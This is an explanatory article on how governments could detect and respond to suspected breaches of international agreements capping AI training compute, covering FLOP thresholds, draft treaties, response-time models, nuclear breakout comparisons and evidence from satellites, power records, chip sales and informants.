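# Responding to suspected breaches of agreements between states that limit AI computing power or training

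## What the agreements would limit and what counts as a breach

An international agreement on AI compute would be a treaty, or a less formal deal between governments, that caps the computing power anyone may use to train AI. Advocates want a cap because they fear that very capable AI systems could escape human control or upset the balance between states, and because governments can count hardware far more easily than they can police ideas. As of early December 2026, no government has publicly joined a binding agreement of this kind, but researchers have drafted several. All the drafts face an old problem in arms control, which is how a state should respond when it suspects another of cheating. Evidence on how states might respond comes from the drafts, US export controls on AI chips, and decades of nuclear, chemical, missile and climate agreements.

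### Compute, FLOP and thresholds

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model to improve its outputs. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that it performs. Specialised processors called AI chips do nearly all of this arithmetic. Because these chips differ in speed, drafters express a stock of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would compute equally fast.

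A simple product connects the chips to the run:

total FLOP = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved × running time

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, give the top speed of an H100 chip as 989 trillion operations a second. A thousand H100s running at half that speed would complete 10^24 operations (a one followed by 24 zeros) in about 23 days. Anyone who knows how many chips a state has and how long they ran can therefore calculate an upper limit on the number of operations it used for training.

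A training threshold is the total FLOP above which an agreement forbids a training run or requires approval for it. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and found that most start from such a threshold. Total FLOP is a usable first filter because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and so possibly more dangerous. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated, so governments can detect compute and cut it off.

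The link between compute and capability is only an observed regularity, though, and it changes over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. On that trend, matching a model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take under 4 × 10^22 FLOP in three years, and an unchanged threshold would miss models it was meant to cover.

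### The MIRI draft's limits

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their model agreement of November 2025, the MIRI draft for short, has these limits at its centre:

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
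| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training run above 10^22 FLOP but below the ban | Allowed with prior approval and monitoring |
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

These limits are low enough to prohibit training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24, again. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because no one knows at what scale danger begins, and they call their figures best guesses. All models that predate the agreement have a lower limit because a state could otherwise take one of today's strong models and improve it with up to the full 10^24 FLOP of further training.

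The developer of a run in the monitored band must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the total FLOP before starting. Inspectors at the facility from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing, and either side may refuse. The draft also restricts some AI research, on the ground that better algorithms would weaken any limit on compute.

The chip limit needs a definition of a cluster, since a state could otherwise spread its chips across several sites and wire them together. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if they work on a job together. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend. Scher and colleagues argue that a cluster below the limit would be far too slow for an illegal run. This is true for the main ban, since sixteen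 H100s at half speed would need four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But the same chips would pass the ceiling for existing models in about five months and enter the monitored band in about two weeks, so some breaches are possible on hardware that a state may lawfully keep hidden.

### What rival drafts forbid, and what they do about violators

Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals set thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil drafted one of those proposals, a treaty for a global compute cap, in 2023. It would ban AI systems above 10^24 FLOP, the same threshold as MIRI's, and regulate those above 10^21. Parties would report suspected dangerous development to the United Nations Security Council, rehearse plans for halting a training run, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. But the draft lists no penalties and leaves the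 creation of an enforcement agency to later talks.

Both texts also use the figure of 10^24 FLOP, but they count operations differently. Miotti and Wasil define a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. The MIRI draft uses either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the raw count in whatever format the developer used, whichever is higher. Developers often train in formats shorter than 32 bits, so the two texts could give different counts for the same run, and a suspected party's lawyers could exploit the difference.

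Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty that would require any developer above the threshold to undergo audits of its models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes could order a pause if it judged the risks unacceptable. A breach would then mean skipping the audits or continuing to train during a pause. Cases about a pause could depend on a judgement of risk, which a suspected party can contest in ways that it cannot contest a count of operations.

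The MIRI draft goes furthest on enforcement. It provides for a dispute process with deadlines, diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a violator's AI development, which may include force. Its weak point is that its Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, decides by consensus, so either could block a council decision about its own conduct. Scher and colleagues accept this as a reflection of the two countries' power, and expect each country to verify and enforce the agreement in parallel with the other.

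*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a closely related text from If Anyone Builds It, keeps the same limits on training and chips but gives the decision to a 15-member council that mostly votes by majority. No single state could then block a case, though it seems unlikely that the United States or China would accept that.

### Kinds of breach

Hidden chips are the easiest breach to define, because under the MIRI draft possession is enough. A state breaks the rule if more than 16 H100-equivalents are kept together outside a monitored facility, even if they are switched off. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building exceed the limit, so the definition covers a careless university laboratory as well as a secret data centre. The companion text also bars obvious ways around the limit, such as splitting a cluster on paper or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

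A run above the threshold may take place on hidden chips, or in a declared building where the operator disguises the work. An approved run of 9 × 10^23 FLOP is lawful, but it becomes a banned run within days if the operator lets it continue. Where one run ends and the next begins can be disputed. The MIRI draft reduces this ambiguity by counting large-scale searches for good training settings as training, provided they update the model's parameters.

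False declarations include an understated estimate of FLOP, an omitted dataset, or a cluster missing from the national inventory, which the sister text requires within 120 days of the treaty taking effect. An inventory of every cluster in a large country would contain some honest mistakes. These look the same as lies on paper, and only a pattern of errors or the size of what is missing begins to distinguish them.

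Obstruction of monitoring means keeping inspectors out, withholding data or tampering with devices on the chips. Of the types of breach, it is the weakest evidence of a government's motives, because a government that is otherwise complying with the treaty may still have commercial or military secrets in the same building. Scher and colleagues address this concern by forbidding inspectors to take away data or storage devices. Their first consequence for withholding data is also mild: the technical authority may refuse permission for the training run.

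No detection is needed when a state defies the agreement openly, either by announcing that it will train past the threshold or by no longer hiding the work. Scher and colleagues concede that their methods for catching covert violations do nothing to prevent overt ones, and they rely on export controls and enforcement for those.

A real case would probably involve several of these breaches at once. A state with a secret data centre has also filed a false inventory and will very likely obstruct an inspection, so the first breach discovered may be the least serious. Under the MIRI draft, unauthorised AI development beyond its training limits counts as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer says it was for. Accusers therefore need not prove intent, but they still have to prove that the training run took place.

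### Governments and companies

Companies train most of the largest AI models, so the first question in many cases would be whether the state is responsible for the breach. Under the MIRI draft, each state promises not to conduct training runs above the thresholds and not to permit any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. A state that discovers such a run must report it and halt it. A government that does both has kept its promise even if a company exceeded the thresholds, but a government that learns of the run and does not report it is itself in breach.

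A satellite image of a large undeclared data centre does not show whether a ministry ordered it or a firm built it without the government's knowledge. The government's response when another state raises the matter is better evidence, which is a reason to ask before accusing. State and private actions are also harder to tell apart where the state owns the company or secretly funds it.

Rented computing power makes it even less clear which government is responsible for a breach. A company in one country can train a model on chips in another, and a rule about entities "within its jurisdiction" doesn't settle which of the two governments must answer. The problem already exists outside any treaty. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese access to advanced chips in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve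 humans, Bessent says*.

### US–China talks in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments whose consent matters most, have agreed to talk about AI but have announced no limit on compute. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump set up a dialogue on AI risks and benefits and agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The two official texts, both in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

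Progress since then has been slow. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. About a week later VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet operational and that the two sides still communicated largely through direct contact between senior officials.

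Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed on human involvement in any major military action that uses AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that the two governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance or settled which operations count as major. Neither government would therefore have a basis for accusing the other of a breach. A threshold in FLOP has faults, but it gives the parties a specific number to refer to in a dispute.

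Trump's position is unclear. VOA reported that he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, but *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, a Bloomberg story published by Mint, reported him saying that both leaders want regulations. The next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported on 3 December that Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year that month.

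### Iklé's question

Drafters of compute agreements have put much of their effort into detection, such as finding chips, counting operations and inspecting buildings. Arms controllers did the same in the 1950s, when the argument over a nuclear test ban was largely about whether instruments could pick up a secret explosion. Fred Iklé, then a strategist at the RAND Corporation, objected to this focus in "After Detection, What?" (*Foreign Affairs*, January 1961). He argued that a government tempted to cheat considers what others will do once they find out, and that the prospect of detection will not deter it if it expects them to do little.

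The point can be put in symbols. Let G be what the violator gains by cheating, p the chance of detection, r the chance that the others respond once they have detected the breach, and C the cost their response imposes. Cheating pays when

G > p × r × C

If the chance of a response (r) is zero, the chance of detection (p) does not matter. If detection is 90 per cent likely and a response to a detected breach is only 20 per cent likely, the violator counts the penalty at 18 per cent of its full weight. Perfect detection would raise that to only 20 per cent, while making a response 60 per cent likely, with detection still at 90 per cent, would raise it to 54 per cent.

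Detection also warns the other parties, who can take precautions or restart their own programmes. The formula makes penalties look more effective than they are in one respect, because it treats G as fixed. If a government expected a secret training run to give it a lasting military lead, it might accept almost any penalty, and the response would have to come in time to take that gain away.

Officials who suspect a breach would first have to estimate how much time they have and judge whether their evidence is good enough. They could then ask the suspected party for an explanation, demand an inspection, seek a formal non-compliance finding, and bargain while a report is pending. If that failed, they could impose sanctions, cut off chips, suspend or leave the agreement, or, in the extreme case, use sabotage or force. If the suspected party returned to compliance, someone would have to verify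 it and close the case. Governments may skip steps or take several at once.

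## How much time there is to respond

The response window is the time between the start of a breach and the point when a response is too late to undo the advantage gained. Its length depends on how many chips the suspected party has, how far beyond the limit it means to go, and what the other parties plan to do in response. Of these, only the number of chips can be calculated exactly.

### From chips to days

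Rearranging the formula for the size of a training run gives its duration:

running time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

Suppose an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second at best, a slight rounding up, and the operator achieves 40 per cent of that. Ten thousand of them then perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second, and reach 10^24 FLOP in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days. The same calculation gives these times for other clusters:

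| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

These figures depend on the assumptions behind them. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, because they assume 50 per cent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. But no plausible change in assumptions would lengthen an estimate of three days to three months.

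The row for 10,000 chips deserves the most attention because satellites may miss data centres smaller than that, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). If the other parties need a week to agree on a response to a cluster of this size, they will be too late to stop a training run just above 10^24 FLOP, which would end on the third day. A run aiming for 10^26 FLOP would by then have used more than twice the legal limit but completed only about 2 per cent of the planned work, so stopping it would deny the suspected party nearly everything it wanted. Outsiders would probably not know at first which kind of run it was.

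The choice of threshold therefore affects the time available to respond as well as the level of risk. Koopmanschap and Barten list recent proposals for outright bans that start anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Scher and colleagues set theirs at 10^24, below the level at which they expect danger with current algorithms, to leave a buffer. If danger began at 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of 10,000 chips that broke a 10^24 limit would still need more than nine months to reach that level, whereas a limit of 10^26 would leave no time between the breach and the danger.

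Two of the listed proposals also cap processing speed, which sets a minimum time to reach the ban. Under one of them, a facility that obeyed a cap of 10^19 operations a second would need just over three years to reach the ban at 10^27 operations. The other allows ten times that speed, so it guarantees only about four months. Neither cap slows a hidden cluster whose owner ignores it.

Officials can gain time by acting on an earlier breach. The MIRI draft forbids undeclared clusters even when they are idle, so if an intelligence agency finds one before training starts, officials have the full length of the run to respond. For chips that inspectors can reach, Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests sampling chips on a rolling basis and looking for saved snapshots of a model in training. To catch a run before it reaches the limit, inspectors would set their detection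 target at a fraction of that limit. This requires a larger sample, because a smaller run leaves traces on fewer chips.

### When a response is too late

A response that aims to stop a training run has to succeed before training ends. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why a missed deadline is hard to make up for. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights (the numbers that training produces) of the largest openly released models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive. Even if a state deleted a dangerous model, it would have no way to prove to others that it had kept no copy. Governments that missed the deadline would have to monitor the use of small clusters everywhere, which is much harder than restricting training.

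Halting a run shortly before the end may not help much. Developers save intermediate versions of a model as they train, and a state that kept the latest one could resume training from it later. A response therefore has to secure the saved versions as well as switch off the chips.

Governments might instead aim to protect themselves by resuming their own development. They would then have to respond within the catch-up time, which is how long a state that secretly resumes development needs to overtake one that keeps to the agreement. This can be much longer than a single training run, because the violator may start from behind.

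### A model of the response window

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out this second deadline in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). He models a leader and a follower that both agree to pause AI development. The pause begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, with the follower six months behind.

Suppose the follower secretly carries on while the leader stands still. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning ideas that reach it from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. In the simplest version of the model, where the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

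T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. The more a follower has relied on diffusion, the longer the last stretch takes. In Gan's main example diffusion initially supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress, and a six-month lead turns into a catch-up time of 12 months.

The leader stays ahead if it restarts before then. Let D be the delay before it detects the breach, ℓ the further delay before its response takes effect, and R the time left in the agreed pause. The condition is

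the smaller of (D + ℓ) and R < catch-up time

R is there because the leader will restart at the end of the pause whether or not it has noticed anything.

The catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.61 months after a year of compliance and 5.74 months after two. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later has more hardware from its first day. The follower can therefore close the gap in capability faster, even though the gap looks the same from outside.

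In Gan's example, a monitoring system meets its standard but still detects a breach too late. Two countries agree on a 24-month pause and build a system designed to detect any breach within a year, which is about right on the first day of the pause. The follower starts cheating at month 12 and is detected ten months later, about six weeks after overtaking the leader. The scheduled restart at month 24 would have come even later.

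If the breach starts at month 18 of the same pause, the follower needs 7.1 months to catch up but the pause ends in six, so the leader restarts before the follower catches up, even if its monitoring has failed completely. On Gan's figures, this holds for breaches that start in roughly the last seven months of a two-year pause. A short pause with a fixed end date is therefore less exposed to slow detection than a long or open-ended one.

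Gan then asks how much monitoring it would take to deter cheating. He gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once there is a 32 per cent chance of detection in time for a response. A shorter window requires more intensive monitoring to maintain that chance, and each country will bear the burden of monitoring only up to what it gains from the agreement. In the main example, the required monitoring reaches that limit at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.89 months.

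The estimate that the agreement is sustainable until month 18.9 is based on a response that takes effect as soon as the alarm sounds. If the response takes one month, the agreement is sustainable only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month spent deciding therefore shortens the agreement's life by about four months. The 32 per cent is enough to deter only a government that weighs its chances as Gan supposes. A government that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

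### How far to trust the model

Gan took the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose the payoffs and monitoring costs for illustration, so none of these dates is a forecast. The paper can support only the claim that the window shrinks during a pause, and even this depends on an assumed condition that a treaty could change.

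Gan assumes that the secret programme's compute doubles every six months. If it did not grow, his equations would give the same catch-up time at every date. An agreement that tracked every new chip from the factory to a monitored building could nearly stop a hidden cluster from growing, since its owner would have only the chips it had concealed at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible today because so few companies make the chips and the machines used to make them. The catch-up time would still change over time if a state diverted chips from declared data centres, because the stock there would keep growing.

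The 12-month starting point, on the other hand, looks generous for a contest between the United States and China. In the main example, the follower's own research produces only as much as the leader could with 1.7 per cent of its compute. Gan also calculates that a follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind and receiving no ideas from it, would catch up in 4.4 months at the start of the pause and in 1.2 months after two years. If the two countries are also level in capability, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, which leaves no time to respond unless a breach must open a substantial lead before it matters.

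Being overtaken may not be a disaster, either. In the main example, a leader that did not react at any point during a 36-month pause would lose its lead but still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. The model's deadline is right only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because the follower could use it to attack or coerce.

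The model also leaves out most of what makes a real response slow. Every alarm in it is true and public, so nobody has to weigh ambiguous evidence or worry about making a false accusation. Gan cites a 1989 US government paper on verifying the START nuclear arms treaty that separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether the cheating matters strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan's D and ℓ have to cover all three, and judging may well take the longest.

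Gan finds that a leader may be unwilling to respond to cheating it has detected. When he uses the risks implied by the AI Futures Project's scenario, which put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 80 per cent, a leader that catches the follower cheating in the first six months would rather keep waiting than restart. Detection then has no consequence, so no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made a race less likely to end in catastrophe. A government that joined an agreement because it feared a race would therefore find it particularly hard to make that threat convincingly.

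### Better algorithms at a fixed threshold

Gan's window shrinks because hardware accumulates. Better algorithms also shorten the time to respond. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to sixty each year.

If efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the time a cluster needs for a given capability after t years is

time after t years = time today ÷ g^t

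Training a model that needs 10^26 FLOP with today's methods would take 290 days on 10,000 chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 96 days after one year, 32 days after two and 11 days after three. If they become sixty times as efficient each year, it would need five days after the first year. A response procedure that takes a month would be fast enough at first but too slow by the third year, even at the lower rate.

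If training became three times as efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match today's runs of 10^26 FLOP after a little over four years. If it became sixty times as efficient each year, this would take less than 14 months. From then on, a developer could build a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today without breaking a limit of 10^24 FLOP, and the other parties would have no breach to respond to.

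One remedy is to keep lowering the threshold. The MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body do so immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. The United States or China could therefore block a lower threshold that would have caught its own programme. A lower threshold also covers smaller clusters, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the threshold falls, finding hidden clusters is the first part of enforcement to fail.

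Smaller clusters can also work together. A hundred sites with sixteen chips each would reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if linking them caused no loss of efficiency. Slow connections between sites make that unrealistic for now, but Barnett lists better methods for distributed training among the developments that could defeat a compute limit. The MIRI draft would prohibit this arrangement because it treats chips that work on one job as one cluster, but no single site would look suspicious.

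A cap on training might also slow algorithmic progress, since researchers need compute to test ideas, but the evidence is mixed. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued 36 advances and found that nine of them needed a negligible number of operations to test. A limit on total FLOP would not have prevented those nine, but a limit on cluster size might have, because they needed a good deal of hardware for short periods. Among the other 27, the compute used for experiments grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, which suggests that a cap would increasingly hinder some lines of work. Barnett thinks governments would have to restrict some research directly to hold AI back for more than a few months.

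### The comparison with nuclear breakout

Nuclear negotiators use a similar concept called breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb after deciding to do so. The American negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted limits on centrifuges and uranium that would lengthen this time from two or three months to at least a year. They reasoned that a year would be long enough for inspectors to notice and governments to react. The MIRI draft borrows the term for a party that tries to create superintelligence before anyone else can stop it.

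The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, plans its work around similar estimates. Its *Safeguards Glossary* defines a significant quantity of each material, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, and gives the estimated time a state would need to turn it into weapon parts. The agency aims to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and one year for natural or low-enriched uranium. A state could still finish the parts before the one-month goal, since the agency estimates that converting plutonium metal takes only seven to ten days.

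A compute inspectorate could set the interval between checks according to how long each facility would need to break the limit. If training runs were limited to 10^24 FLOP, a monthly check would just about suffice for a declared site with 1,000 chips. A site with 100,000 chips could complete a forbidden run overnight, so it would need continuous monitoring.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weakest on the amount that inspectors need to detect. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb takes, and that amount does not change, so the IAEA has been able to keep the same detection goals for decades. Nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model, and better algorithms reduce the number by about two-thirds every year. An AI inspectorate would therefore have to revise its goals continually, and the states it inspects would argue over each revision.

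Preparing to break a limit on AI training also leaves fewer traces than preparing to enrich uranium for a bomb. A state that wants to turn low-enriched uranium into bomb material has to run it through centrifuges again, and inspectors at a declared plant can look for altered piping or missing cylinders. A data centre can switch from serving customers to a forbidden training run within a day, using the same chips and changing only the software.

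## Judging whether the evidence is good enough to act on

Outsiders can't watch a training run directly. They may see a building, a power line or a gap in a sales record, or hear from someone who claims to have worked inside, but each of these can have an innocent explanation. Until inspectors arrive, officials depend on such informants and on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals collection and other remote monitoring. Estimates of how well these methods work come from other fields and from studies of data centres whose owners mostly weren't hiding them.

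### Satellite and heat images

Cooling equipment makes a data centre recognisable from above. Ten thousand H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that they fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres that needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on a building this small is unusual. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning.

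Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, based on a single test in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. They think even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if the owner is hiding the site.

Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, analysts may miss even the largest sites if they don't know where to look, because the buildings are generic. A warehouse can have the same footprint, and a nearby substation may serve another customer.

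Ordinary satellite images don't show the chips inside a data centre. Epoch AI, a research group that maps data centres, estimates their capacity from the cooling equipment. It says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the true cooling capacity may be half or double its estimate. A site that analysts estimate has 10,000 chips might therefore have as few as 5,000 or as many as 20,000, and could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in anywhere from a day and a half to six days.

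Images are most useful for checking a written claim. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at a data centre belonging to the AI company xAI, which had permits for 15. A treaty that required states to declare their sites would give analysts many more claims to check. Older images can also help, because those taken before the roof went on may show where the racks would go.

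Infrared images can reveal heat from a building that looks ordinary. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, consider them promising, but note that a state could build underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, found that satellites would probably not detect the heat from an underwater cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents except in shallow, calm water. Construction would be easier to spot, because few shipyards can make the pressure vessels and only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables. Repairs would also be a serious problem. Meta's training run for its Llama 3 model, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and a technician has to fix many common faults by hand. Teague and colleagues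 conclude that a state that cheats would more likely build underground or disguise a site on land.

### Power use

A data centre draws nearly constant power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A site's total electricity use also limits how much computing it can have done. If 10,000 chips draw 10 MW, a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses about 700 MWh.

Many lawful businesses have the same steady electricity demand. Koopmanschap and Barten list smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories, as well as 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with an average capacity of 75 MW. At 1 MW the list also includes large hospitals and cold stores, and at 100 kW it includes millions of businesses. The suspected party can also generate its own power, which would not appear in the grid's records. Where records do exist, other governments need the utility's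 cooperation or a spy to get them.

Power records and satellite images fail for different reasons, so each is a good check on the other. A building that looks like a warehouse in satellite images may still draw 10 MW at three in the morning. Neither source can distinguish a cryptocurrency mine from an AI cluster, so officials would need purchase records or an on-site inspection to tell which it is.

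### Gaps in chip records

Sales records cover far more of the world's chips than satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, including some smaller companies it knows about. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for.

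That million is a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding, not a count of hidden chips. No treaty currently requires owners to declare their chips, and a chip may be missing from the records because a small firm bought it, a reseller has it in a warehouse or a smuggler got it past export controls. The 1.12 million chips attributed to China are also not evidence of a secret programme.

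The bound is also too high to be reassuring. If each chip matched an H100, 1 per cent of the million chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in three days. Knowing who owns the chips also does not establish where they are. Epoch has identified the buildings that house about 15 per cent of the 20.2 million chips, although it looked only for large sites.

Customs and bank records can help fill gaps in the evidence. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for a surge in chip imports beyond what a country's declared sites need. A company that expects an export ban would also stockpile chips, so officials would have to find out where the chips went. The United States already checks buyers of its arms exports before and after delivery through its Blue Lantern programme, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar checks for AI hardware.

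### Checks on declared chips

At a declared site, inspectors need to find out what the chips have been doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method in which the operator logs every job and inspectors rerun a sample on computers that both sides trust. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run.

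Ruling out a training run requires very good records. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 H100-hours. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 90 per cent of them to rule out a run that month. With 100,000 chips, they would have to account for 99 per cent. An honest operator would fail this test if it kept slightly careless logs or had a commercial secret to protect.

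Sometimes the declared purpose is suspicious. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of compute on weather simulations. Inspectors could test the claim by rerunning some of the jobs or asking the company for the forecasts. They might instead try to infer the type of work from the chips' power draw, but Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult when a state is trying to deceive inspectors.

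### Insiders and intercepted messages

An insider can reveal things that satellites can't, such as the purpose of a training run or which official ordered it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well for a wide range of claims. Wasil and colleagues point to the US securities regulator, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three informants exposed misuse of customers' funds at Merrill Lynch, which then paid $415 million in a 2016 settlement. The regulator awarded the informants $83 million in 2018.

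Large rewards for information also attract people who make up stories. An informant may want money, asylum or revenge, or may honestly misunderstand a project he saw only part of. Officials can ask him for details he could not have read in the news, such as the position of a loading bay or the date of a delivery, and check them against images and shipping records.

Intercepted messages are of limited use as evidence of AI training. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cluster's internal network. Only occasional downloads and uploads cross the outside network, and an operator can eliminate even those by disconnecting the cluster. Investigators can still intercept conversations among the people involved, but officials who discuss a large run may be planning one, boasting to a superior or preparing in case the agreement collapses. An intercept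 that names a site and a date is much more useful, because analysts can check it against satellite images.

### From signals to probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a breach after an alarm:

probability of a breach = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

The prior is the probability of a breach before the alarm. The detection rate is the chance that a real breach sets off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the chance that an innocent state does. Suppose, for illustration, that the prior is 2 per cent, the detection rate 90 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 such cases, 20 involve a breach, and 18 of these raise an alarm. Another 98 alarms come from the 980 innocent cases. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or 15.5 per cent, are genuine.

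The 15.5 per cent then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence. If a second, independent and equally good source also raises an alarm, the probability of a breach rises to 62 per cent, and a third such alarm raises it to 94 per cent. If the second source finds nothing, the probability falls back to 2 per cent.

Agreement between sources is strong evidence only if the sources are independent. Suppose that half of the false alarms come from something like a lawful cryptocurrency mine, which triggers every sensor at once. Each source still has a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, but two alarms now raise the probability of a breach to only 24 per cent. A third lowers it slightly, to 23 per cent, because the mine always triggers all three sources, whereas a real breach sometimes escapes one. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analysed this effect in legal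 and archaeological evidence, and found that even a small chance of a shared fault makes high confidence very hard to reach. Officials with three agreeing reports should therefore check whether all three go back to the same building, informant or assumption.

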